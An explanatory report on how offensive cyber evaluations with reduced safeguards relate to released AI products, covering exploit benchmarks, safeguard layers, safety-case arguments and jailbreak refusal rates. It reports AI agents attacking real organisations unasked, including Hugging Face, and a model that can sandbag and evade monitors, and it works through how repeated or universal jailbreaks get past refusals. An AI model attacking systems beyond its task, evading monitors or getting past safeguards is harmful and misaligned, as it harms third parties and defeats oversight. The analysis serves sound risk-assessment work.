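# Do offensive cyber evaluations run with reduced safeguards show what consumer AI products can do?

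## What the tests measure and what a released product contains

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AI companies run these tests on their own models before release. Government bodies, above all the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and specialist contractors also run them. The testers choose the software around the model and how much computing it may use, and they usually switch off some of its safeguards. Safeguards are everything that limits harmful use or behaviour of the finished product, including trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account controls. Most people know AI models only as finished products, such as a chat application or a coding assistant, and how much the test results show about those products is disputed.

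In the summer of 2026, two of OpenAI's testing partners, AISI and a security company named Irregular, found that models under test had gone beyond the exercise and interacted with real systems on the internet. In an account published on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) stressed that some cyber evaluations deliberately reduce safeguards to measure underlying capability, "not how models ordinarily behave in publicly available deployments". AISI's *Incident Report* likewise cautions that the institute had allowed internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers (separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests or outputs), and that no model is released to the public in that state. AISI still told businesses to prepare, because the behaviour it saw could become more common as models become more capable and easier to access.

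Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, at "Critical", the higher of the two cyber levels in OpenAI's safety framework. The company kept the most advanced cyber functions from ordinary customers. Its evidence included tests with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI therefore treats this kind of test as a poor guide to ordinary behaviour but also as sufficient grounds for restricting part of a product. Both views can be right, because a test may reveal nothing about normal use and still show what somebody could get out of the model if the safeguards failed.

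### Three kinds of test

Capture-the-flag tasks are the simplest format. The model receives a small target system and some tools, and it must find and submit a hidden string, the flag. AISI grades its tasks in four levels, from technical non-expert to expert, and used them to test Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, each run could use up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones, and AISI averaged the results of five runs.

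Unlike an attacker, a model in these exercises is told what to look for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the association of the large AI developers, acknowledges this limitation and two others. The models' training data may have included solutions to public exercises, and developers give their models different tools, which makes scores hard to compare.

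An exploit benchmark tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 such flaws from ordinary programs, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the agent (the model plus the software that lets it act) receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default it does not receive the repair. It then has two hours to develop that input into an attack on a separate target machine and retrieve a flag it does not have permission to read. An attempt succeeds only if a second AI agent also reviews the full record and confirms that the attack used the assigned flaw, not an easier one. In the main experiment, the target software ran without its standard defences, which are separate from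 the safeguards on the model. Academic groups designed the benchmark. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose employees are among the co-authors, advised, arranged access to models and helped run some of the experiments.

Similar benchmarks define success differently, so a headline percentage means little without knowing what it counts. In *CyberGym*, which has 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects, the agent mainly has to reproduce the flaw, which is well short of an attack. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and divides the path from reaching the faulty code to full control into 16 steps, each of which a program verifies. Its agents see the repair but no input that triggers the flaw, the reverse of ExploitGym's default. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but the scoring gives full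 marks for a flaw if just one of five attempts reaches full control.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must complete a long series of steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network. AISI estimates that the work would take humans 20 hours, and it counts how many steps a model completes within 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. AISI had explicitly directed the model to attack and given it access to the network, and there were no defenders to notice and respond. For that reason, AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems.

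In all three formats, an AI system works alone on an assigned target. The Frontier Model Forum lists a format that better reflects how customers use AI, the controlled trial. Some participants do security tasks with an AI system and others use existing tools such as a search engine. The difference in their results shows how much the AI system helps a person. The Forum also describes three points at which developers test: before applying any safety measures, to find the model's maximum capability; after adding safeguards, to see how much they reduce it; and as close as possible to release, because late training may have changed the model. Tests with reduced safeguards are meant to find the maximum capability, even when the model has long been on sale.

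### What stands between the model and the customer

A released product consists of layers, which OpenAI's documents on Astra describe. The bottom layer is the model itself, the trained network that contains the ability to write an exploit.

Training has also taught that network to refuse. According to the Forum, safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability intact, so further training or a manipulative prompt can bring it out again. Astra has two settings for refusals. The standard setting allows dual-use work (work that serves both attackers and defenders), most of which is ruled out by the stricter setting that OpenAI applies to accounts it rates as higher risk.

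The next component is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's message. OpenAI ranks these instructions above the user's own and tests whether users can override them. Another component is the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model without a harness can describe an attack, while a model in a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex can also run a command, look at the result and try again.

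The released product also includes classifiers. With Astra, a fast filter sorts every conversation by topic and sends anything related to cybersecurity to a slower model, which classifies the answer by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activations as it generates text. If they suggest that harmful output is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check clears it. Prohibited uses for ordinary customers include large-scale automated vulnerability hunting and exploit chaining.

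Another monitor checks the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding its user's instructions, and it can pause or end the conversation. It runs while the agent is acting, and OpenAI admits that it may miss things and that harm can occur before it intervenes.

The outermost layer concerns the customer. A provider can respond to repeated attempts at forbidden work by reviewing the account, applying a more restrictive configuration, or suspending or banning the customer. This layer also includes usage limits, though their purpose is largely commercial. Subscribers have an allowance and developers pay by the token, so only a customer willing to pay can use the 100 million tokens that AISI allows for one attempt at a cyber range.

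Which of these layers a customer encounters depends on which product is meant. A chat application, a coding agent, a programming interface that other firms build on, and a special tier for vetted security workers can all use the same model. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user whose task the monitor has paused may be able to review the task and let it continue, but in the programming interface the task stops. The monitor for unauthorised actions does not run in one such interface, Chat Completions, because the model cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. In the Responses interface, some requests carry no lasting identifier. The system can send alerts about these requests but cannot link them into one history or stop them.

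The widest difference comes from the special tier, Daybreak Blue, which is OpenAI's access programme for defenders. With it, Astra completes 92 per cent of test tasks that call for a proof-of-concept exploit, against 2.4 per cent without it. *Path to Astra* states in a note that the Astra benchmark results reflect Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration". This complicates the contrast between laboratory and product, because such scores describe something that OpenAI means to offer to customers, though only to very few of them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the most advanced cyber features would at first go to a small group of testers.

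### Which layers come off, and why

Testers usually remove a product's classifiers and seldom strip it down to the bare network. AISI, as a trusted partner of the developers, may switch the classifiers off. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI and Anthropic access programmes that lift only the filters acting while the model runs. The trained refusals stayed, and the researchers counted 36 cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 declined to continue for safety reasons, so its score is probably a little lower than it would be without those refusals. A developer can also test a "helpful-only" version without the trained refusals, as OpenAI does for some biological risks.

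The tests often keep the product's harness too. The agents in ExploitGym ran in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, command-line tools that customers use. Lee and Brumley tested models both in a plain interface, with the same six tools for every model, and in their developers' own software. Account controls hardly affect a tester who works by agreement with the developer, and the tester sets the budget.

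AISI says it tests this way because it wants to assess the maximum capability. Wang and colleagues tested without filters to avoid distorting their measurement of what the model can do. When they restored OpenAI's default filters and used the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit. That result reflects the filters rather than the model's capability, since GPT-5.5 had solved 120 tasks without them.

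Developers also have a practical reason to test with reduced safeguards. Their safety frameworks require stronger protection before release once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Measuring capability with that protection in place would be circular, because the measurement determines how much protection the model needs. Safeguards can also fail or change from one month to the next, while the model keeps the underlying ability. These are good reasons to run the tests, but the scores do not predict what happens when a member of the public types the same request into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", a condition that allows for this difference because tools and access vary between products.

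### Could it, and would it?

People who ask what a product can do may have either of two worries. The first is that a person could use it to carry out an attack. That depends on the model's capability, meaning what it can do when someone directs it, and on how well the product's safeguards stop that person. The second is that the product would attack something unasked, which depends on the model's propensity, meaning how often it does things nobody requested.

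OpenAI's threat model covers both malicious actors who use Astra to build exploits and unauthorised actions the model takes on its own. Its safeguards are divided in roughly the same way. Refusals, misuse classifiers and account controls are aimed at malicious users. To guard against unauthorised actions by the model, OpenAI uses alignment training, which is meant to keep the model within its instructions, and a monitor of its reasoning and actions.

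Capability and propensity also require different evidence. One verified success proves that an ability exists, so a tester looking for capability can coax the model, spend money and repeat attempts freely to make the search more thorough. Propensity is a rate, and it may change considerably with the task, instructions or filters. Reduced safeguards therefore only slightly weaken a claim about what a model can do, but they greatly weaken a claim about how it ordinarily behaves. OpenAI's sentence of 4 August is well founded as a remark about propensity. It is an incomplete answer for someone who fears deliberate misuse, because that risk depends on the safeguards that the test left out.

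AISI's July 2026 evaluation produced evidence from the same runs about both what agents can do and what they do without being asked. The agents were told to attack a simulated network, and how far they got measures their capability. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent also acted against real people or organisations, which nobody had asked it to do. AISI cannot yet say how likely such conduct is in other settings. The same question applies to OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another cyber evaluation that month.

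A chat window without tools can advise an attacker who carries out the steps himself, but it cannot attack anyone unasked. A coding agent with a command line and an open internet connection could do either, and is much closer to what AISI was testing.

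## What a pass or a failure in the laboratory can prove

If testers switch off a model's safeguards, give it good tools and a large budget, and it still cannot break into a simulated network, a customer using the same model inside a filtered product should not be able to either. If the model does break in, the test does not show whether a customer could do the same, because the product's filters might stop every attempt.

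An inequality makes the reasoning exact. Let R be the rate at which attempts at one given task succeed. It depends on whether the safeguards are on or off, on who does the elicitation (the effort to draw out a model's best performance), and on whether the model and its tools are those of the test or those of the release. Then:

R(on, attacker, released) ≤ R(off, attacker, released) ≤ R(off, tester, released) ≤ R(off, tester, tested)

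Treating the laboratory result as an upper limit on what an attacker can do with the product requires assuming that safeguards never add capability, that attackers are no better than testers at eliciting the model's capabilities, and that the product has gained no tools or updates since the test.

If all of that holds, the product's success rate can be anything from zero up to the laboratory rate, so a laboratory rate of zero means the product's rate is zero too. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 solved 13 per cent of the tasks without OpenAI's filters and none with them. A weaker filter or a more persistent user could have raised the filtered rate to as much as 13 per cent.

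A run of failures does not prove that a model's success rate is zero. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that Mythos Preview completed a second AISI range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts and that every other model failed all ten. A model with a true success rate of 26 per cent would still fail all ten attempts about once in twenty. OpenAI allows 16 attempts at each of its own cyber ranges, and a model with a true success rate of 17 per cent would fail all 16 about as often. Attackers can also keep trying. If an attack works once in a hundred tries and the tries are independent, someone who makes a hundred has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

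A failure proves even less if the task had no solution. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70 per cent of the software flaws in the test allow the required attack in the default setting.

### Where the inequality breaks

The safest of the assumptions is that safeguards never add capability, because a filter can block an attempt but cannot improve it. Producing the same model without its safeguards is difficult, because testers cannot switch off trained refusals as they can a classifier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the company's danger levels and the duties attached to them, calls for tests on a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and concedes that this "may require a separate model variant". That variant could be slightly worse at hacking than the model on sale. A safeguard could also, in principle, improve the results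 of an agent that spends its budget trying to cheat, if a monitor blocked the cheating and left more time for the assigned task.

It is much less safe to assume that attackers can get no more out of a model than testers can. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes thorough elicitation as trying many prompts, adding tools and agent software, training the model further on suitable examples, and continuing until the gains become small. An attacker may still do better, because people who discover better methods have reasons to keep them secret, and a state may own a private collection of software flaws to train a model on. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose that developers leave a margin of safety, setting the danger line low enough that some improvement in the outside world does not carry the model past a level that matters.

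A model may also fail because it gives up early. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, according to a passage from the ExploitGym paper quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it judged the flaw impossible to exploit. Some of those judgements were presumably right, but a tester who pressed it to continue might have got a higher score.

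Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides what it can do, would be worse. Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of it. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra could strategically underperform in evaluations without its monitors catching it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade them, so the finding is not evidence that Astra deliberately lowered its cyber scores.

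The *Preparedness Framework* concludes that any one round of elicitation gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. To conclude that a product is safe, however, a developer needs an upper limit on what attackers can get out of the model. The developer therefore has to judge whether the testers were thorough enough for the lower limit to be close to the upper one.

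The remaining assumption, that the product is no stronger than the version tested, fails whenever a company keeps working on the product. An early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, according to Epoch AI, while the version that Anthropic's partners received in April 2026 was well ahead. A tester who had seen only the early version would have underestimated what the partners got. New software around an unchanged model can also make a product stronger than the version tested. Less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added to its system card an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, significant new features can make an earlier assessment out of date and require a new one.

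That rule binds OpenAI, but other firms also build products on its models. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a documented safety argument for the underlying model, which they could use as a basis for their own, and that developers do not currently provide one.

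### The inability argument

For several years AI companies justified their releases by pointing to their models' failures in the laboratory. The formal version of this reasoning comes from safety engineering. The nuclear and railway industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues wrote a safety case template for the cyber risks of AI and distinguished several arguments a developer could make. An inability argument is that the system cannot do the harmful thing "even absent any safeguards". A control argument is that it cannot do so given the safeguards in place, and a trustworthiness argument is that it could but will reliably behave well. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood, and observed that developers already mostly depended on it, whether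 or not they said so.

The template starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to test results. The developer first picks the easiest routes to serious harm, since a model that cannot manage those should not be a concern on harder ones. Each route combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses capture-the-flag tasks that represent the method, and sets the pass mark by finding out how people of different skill levels perform on them. If the model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the developer can rule out that route.

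Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", ways that a step in the argument can fail. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on. Volunteers in an experiment may be less determined than an attacker. The test results cover only familiar kinds of attack. For novel ones, the template relies on monitoring after release and on a plan to take the model offline, which a company would have strong commercial reasons to avoid doing.

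*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also sketched an inability case, which rests on the system not being capable enough to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to", but cautioned that such a case might not be sound. A few months later, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used the cyber template to study how much confidence such arguments deserve, and described good inability cases as a near-term priority.

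OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 that it had so far been confident its models were safe to release because even the most advanced were not capable enough, without safeguards, to pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. It expected this to change soon. Between August and November 2025, its newest models' score on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27 to 76 per cent, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI said it would plan as though every new model could reach "High", the lower of its two cyber levels. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

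Next, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, stated that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the preliminary evidence on Astra as one reason to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment during training. The company confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

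OpenAI needed a different argument to release Astra, and said that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In the template's terms, this combines a control argument, which rests on refusals, classifiers, monitors and restricted access, with a trustworthiness argument, which rests on Astra's training to stay within its instructions. The evidence is also different, and includes two measures of Astra's behaviour rather than its hacking ability. The first is how often Astra refuses when people try to trick it. The second comes from a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which OpenAI reported that Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

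A control argument also requires more assumptions than an inability argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a template in which the system can cause serious harm but is restricted from doing so, nobody will modify it to remove the restriction, and nobody will steal its weights, the parameters of the trained network. An inability argument doesn't need the assumption about theft, because a thief gains little from a model that can't cause the harm. Developers can hardly make a control argument for open-weight models, because users can modify them as they like.

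The problem of the missing upper limit remains, but it now applies to tests of safeguards. Under the inability argument, the decisive evidence was the model's failure at its tasks. Now it is the testers' failure to get past the safeguards, which is also only as good as the effort they put in. One of those safeguards, monitoring, has weakened. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and reveals less incriminating information in it, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage. An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. That question mattered little while developers could still point to their models' inability.

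### Does "Critical" describe the model or the product?

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that a "tool-augmented model" can, with no person involved, discover and write "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, and a hardened system has strong defences. The second condition is that the model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones.

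This wording describes something between the bare network and the finished product. The phrase "tool-augmented" adds tools to the network, which cannot attack anything without them. OpenAI dropped the phrase when it restated the threshold in August and September 2026, but its plain-language version restored the idea with the condition "with the right tools and access". Safeguards, customers and prices are not part of the definition, so Astra would still have been rated Critical even if OpenAI had blocked every cyber request from every customer.

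The Critical rating applies to the model rather than the product, because a Critical model needs safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate standards of protection. OpenAI assesses the product separately, in a Safeguards Report that considers how the planned deployment could lead to severe harm and whether the protections are sufficient.

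Other companies define their thresholds differently. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of its members' thresholds, Microsoft's top level depends largely on who uses the model. The test is how much a low-skilled person gains from it, or whether an expert with ample resources could use it to develop new attacks. Meta uses outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network. The Forum regards capability thresholds like OpenAI's as easier to test than thresholds that state a level of risk outright, but as a less direct measure of risk.

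This is still not easy, because "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement, and the Forum acknowledges that companies have not agreed on what good protection consists of. OpenAI's public evidence for Astra includes expert-led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra turned unknown flaws in the browser into an attack that ran commands on the host computer, and combined several flaws in the operating system to gain full administrator rights. These results are impressive, but two systems are too few to show whether the model could do the same to "many". OpenAI based its decision on its whole investigation, most of which outsiders cannot check.

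### Misread results or the right measure

OpenAI's statement of 4 August is the plainest version of the view that people misread tests with reduced safeguards. The best support for that view is in *Path to Astra*, where OpenAI said that, after retrospective testing, it believed the production safeguards of July 2026 would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If that is right, the attack depended on a configuration that nobody can buy. However, the claim is the company's own, and its announcement gives no figures from the test.

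Some sceptics also doubt the capability itself. In arguments that Epoch AI collected, they pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had highlighted. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model outdid earlier tools.

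Many readers also suspected that the story was a publicity stunt. Willison counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News about the attack on Hugging Face. He replied that a stunt would have required the victim's participation. This is a good answer to the claim that the attack was invented, because Hugging Face had published its own account five days before OpenAI identified its models as the attackers, and had reported the attack to law enforcement.

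Two critics of OpenAI's announcement give little support to the view that the tests exaggerate, because both accept that the attack happened and was serious. In *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, Combs quotes Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, calling the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". She argued that OpenAI had played the matter down by presenting it as a "partnership" and a story about what models can do, which drew attention away from what the company had done. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. He said people would demand accountability, not marvel at the chemical.

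Others think reduced-safeguard tests measure the right thing. AISI runs them for that reason, and under OpenAI's own framework, testers are meant to approximate everything a determined adversary could extract. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both relaxed some external safeguards, which OpenAI described as common practice for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Supporters of these tests point out that safeguards fail, sometimes without warning. Users also have different levels of access, so a result that is irrelevant to a default account may describe quite well what a vetted security worker can do, or a criminal who has stolen that worker's login.

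Supporters of this view also expect tests to miss things. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned after its work on OpenAI's o3 that testing capability before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. Since then, an internal OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods has shown unwanted behaviour in limited use that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and restored it only after writing new tests and strengthening the safeguards. If laboratory tests can miss this much, reading too little into them is as real a danger as reading too much.

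Epoch AI's answer to the sceptics weighs the evidence most carefully. Some comparisons that put GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview had used the early version, and others had used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. On an index that combines about fifteen benchmarks, the April version was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure about the discovery of new flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

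The review concludes that the capabilities are more than hype and would probably force defenders to repair flaws much faster "if made widely available". This is consistent with the sceptics' best evidence, that no catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5. Customers received the model with its filters on, so the quiet release shows little about what it can do without them. For the same reason, the exploits that GPT-5.5 wrote with its filters off do not show that the product was dangerous. Whether a product makes such capabilities widely available depends on how often its safeguards fail when someone tries to get past them, which a test with the safeguards off cannot measure.

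## The safeguards that testers switch off

GPT-6 Astra gives customers much less help with an attack than it gives OpenAI's testers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym in tests without production safeguards. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 and 30.3 per cent. Both benchmarks require a model to write exploits for known software flaws. The version of Astra on sale helps with secure code review and patching, but it refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are small working attacks that demonstrate a flaw. It would therefore usually refuse a task from either benchmark.

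These scores need careful interpretation even as measures of the unprotected model. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included some of ExploitBench's older flaws, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on that version. Sol scored 5.5 per cent, or 11.5 per cent when fewer of its runs hit a limit on the number of turns. For ExploitGym, OpenAI used an updated edition with 869 tasks and no time limit, so its percentages cannot be compared with the 13 per cent that GPT-5.5 scored in the original two-hour test.

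Readers can also easily credit a product with a score from a different configuration. OpenAI's comparison table lists a score of 30.4 per cent on ExploitGym for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but OpenAI explains in a footnote that the Fable scores on this benchmark come from Mythos, "which is Fable with fewer safeguards".

### Classifiers off and refusals reduced

Testers use phrases such as "classifiers off" and "reduced cyber refusals" for different changes, though the phrases sound interchangeable. Switching off the classifiers doesn't change the model or its trained refusals. Reducing refusals changes the model itself, usually through further training, and the resulting model may still run behind classifiers.

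The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran with reduced cyber refusals and without the production classifiers, according to *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, a commentary by the security vendor ThreatDown on the two companies' accounts. Astra's ExploitBench score comes from a milder condition, Daybreak Blue access, which removes the filters but keeps the trained refusals.

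OpenAI sells both conditions to approved customers, so it has measured them separately. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised security work. OpenAI tested three configurations on the same set of advanced requests, including exploit chains and ways to bypass a login. Ordinary Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them, Sol with Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters, completed 2.0 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. Removing the filters made almost no difference because Sol refused these requests even without them.

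For less extreme work the result was the reverse. OpenAI reports that Daybreak Blue raised Sol's completion of proof-of-concept tasks from 5 to 90 per cent. Sol was evidently willing to write most of those exploits, and the filters had been stopping it. Astra shows the same pattern:

| Type of request | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
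| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming (authorised mock attacks) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced requests | 1.5% | 2.0% | – | 3.5% |

The table also shows why Astra can refuse nearly all the advanced requests under Daybreak Blue and still score 100 per cent on ExploitBench with the same settings. Daybreak Blue allows proof-of-concept work. A task that supplies a known flaw, its official patch and a laboratory copy of the software looks like such work, unlike a request to break into somebody's live system.

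These percentages measure how often a model does what the user asked, not how often an attack would work. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied far more often than Sol, yet Sol with Daybreak Blue scored higher on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns, and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher on ExploitGym. Training changed GPT-5.6-Cyber's skills as well as its refusals, so the comparison cannot isolate how refusals affect scores. Still, Sol's trained refusals clearly did not stop it from scoring well.

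Refusals can badly distort other capability tests too. Astra scored 63 per cent on a set of questions about troubleshooting biology laboratory work. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper limit, the score rose to 90 per cent. A tester who leaves trained refusals in place therefore has to check whether the model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because it refused. The difference also matters to anyone worried about malicious customers, since a clever prompt might get around a refusal but cannot give the model a skill it lacks.

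### How often trick prompts work

The completion rates apply to undisguised requests. A malicious customer is likely to disguise the request, and OpenAI tests for this separately. In that test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's trained refusals, and Sol refused 59 per cent.

OpenAI built the set from prompts that attacker models wrote when instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI also uses one of these attackers, GPT-Red, in safety training. It took half the prompts from an attacker that had not helped produce Astra's training data, to test whether Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar tricks. Every model faces the same prompts and passes if it declines to give unsafe help. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Astra is 88.4 to 94.4 per cent, and its width suggests that the set contains a few hundred prompts.

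The classifiers were off in this test too, but to measure how well the model refuses without them, rather than how well it can attack, as in a capability test. The remaining 8.5 per cent is therefore the share of trick prompts that got past the model's own refusals, which are one layer of the product's safeguards. The classifiers would have blocked some of the resulting answers, and some might have been of little use to an attacker.

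OpenAI warns that the prompts are unrepresentative of ordinary traffic, so 8.5 per cent is far too high an estimate of how often Astra gives dangerous help to the average customer. It could still be too low for a determined attacker. The attacker models wrote their prompts to defeat Astra's predecessors, so those older models were bound to do badly on them. A real attacker in September 2026 would look for prompts that defeat Astra.

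For that reason, OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which the attacker reads the model's answers and changes its approach over several turns. The model passes at a given number of attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra again improved on earlier models, against attackers quite different from the ones in its training. This test is better evidence than the fixed set because persistence distinguishes malicious customers from curious ones.

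Cybersecurity was nevertheless Astra's weakest category on the fixed set. It refused more of the prompts about biology and violence, between 94.7 and 98.3 per cent. A plausible reason is that attack and defence need much of the same knowledge, so the model has to allow more cyber requests. The cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September refused fewer of the cyber prompts than Astra did, with GPT-6 Luna at 87.5 per cent and GPT-6 Sol at 79.8 per cent, though OpenAI classifies both as less capable attackers than Astra.

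Refusals do not improve with every release. In November 2026 OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reported a decline. The newsletter thezvi quotes the company as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", and judges that this partly mitigated the problem. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity, as it had the first Astra. The 91.5 per cent figure therefore applies to one model in September 2026, and it would be a mistake to apply it to later products sold under the Astra name.

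### From one request to a whole attack

Simple arithmetic shows why 8.5 per cent is not the chance that an attack succeeds. For illustration, the example assumes that every request has the same 8.5 per cent chance of passing, that requests are independent, and that nothing else blocks the attack.

Someone who needs only one answer and makes ten requests gets at least one through with probability

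1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59,

or about 59 per cent. Someone who needs all ten answers, because each is a step in a longer attack, and who gets one try at each, succeeds with probability

0.085¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000000002,

which is about two chances in a hundred billion. The same refusal rate looks feeble in one case and impregnable in the other.

The reassuring figure depends heavily on the attacker having only one try at each step. The chance of completing all ten steps rises to about 0.5 per cent with ten tries per step, 49 per cent with 30, and 89 per cent with 50. On average a step takes about 12 tries, so the whole attack would need around 120 requests, which a program could send in minutes.

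It is also unrealistic to treat the requests as independent. OpenAI focuses most on universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned. An attacker who finds one early can use it for all the later steps. At the opposite extreme from independence, a given trick would get either all ten requests through or none of them. If 8.5 per cent of tricks worked, the chance of getting at least one answer would fall from 59 per cent to 8.5 per cent, while the chance of getting all ten would rise from practically zero to 8.5 per cent. Real attacks fall somewhere between these extremes. The requests in an attack also differ in how often they get through. OpenAI recognises in its threat model that a user can cause harm by combining individually permissible steps across several sessions, accounts and products. Such steps get through nearly every time, so the attacker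 has to trick the model only on the few that look dangerous.

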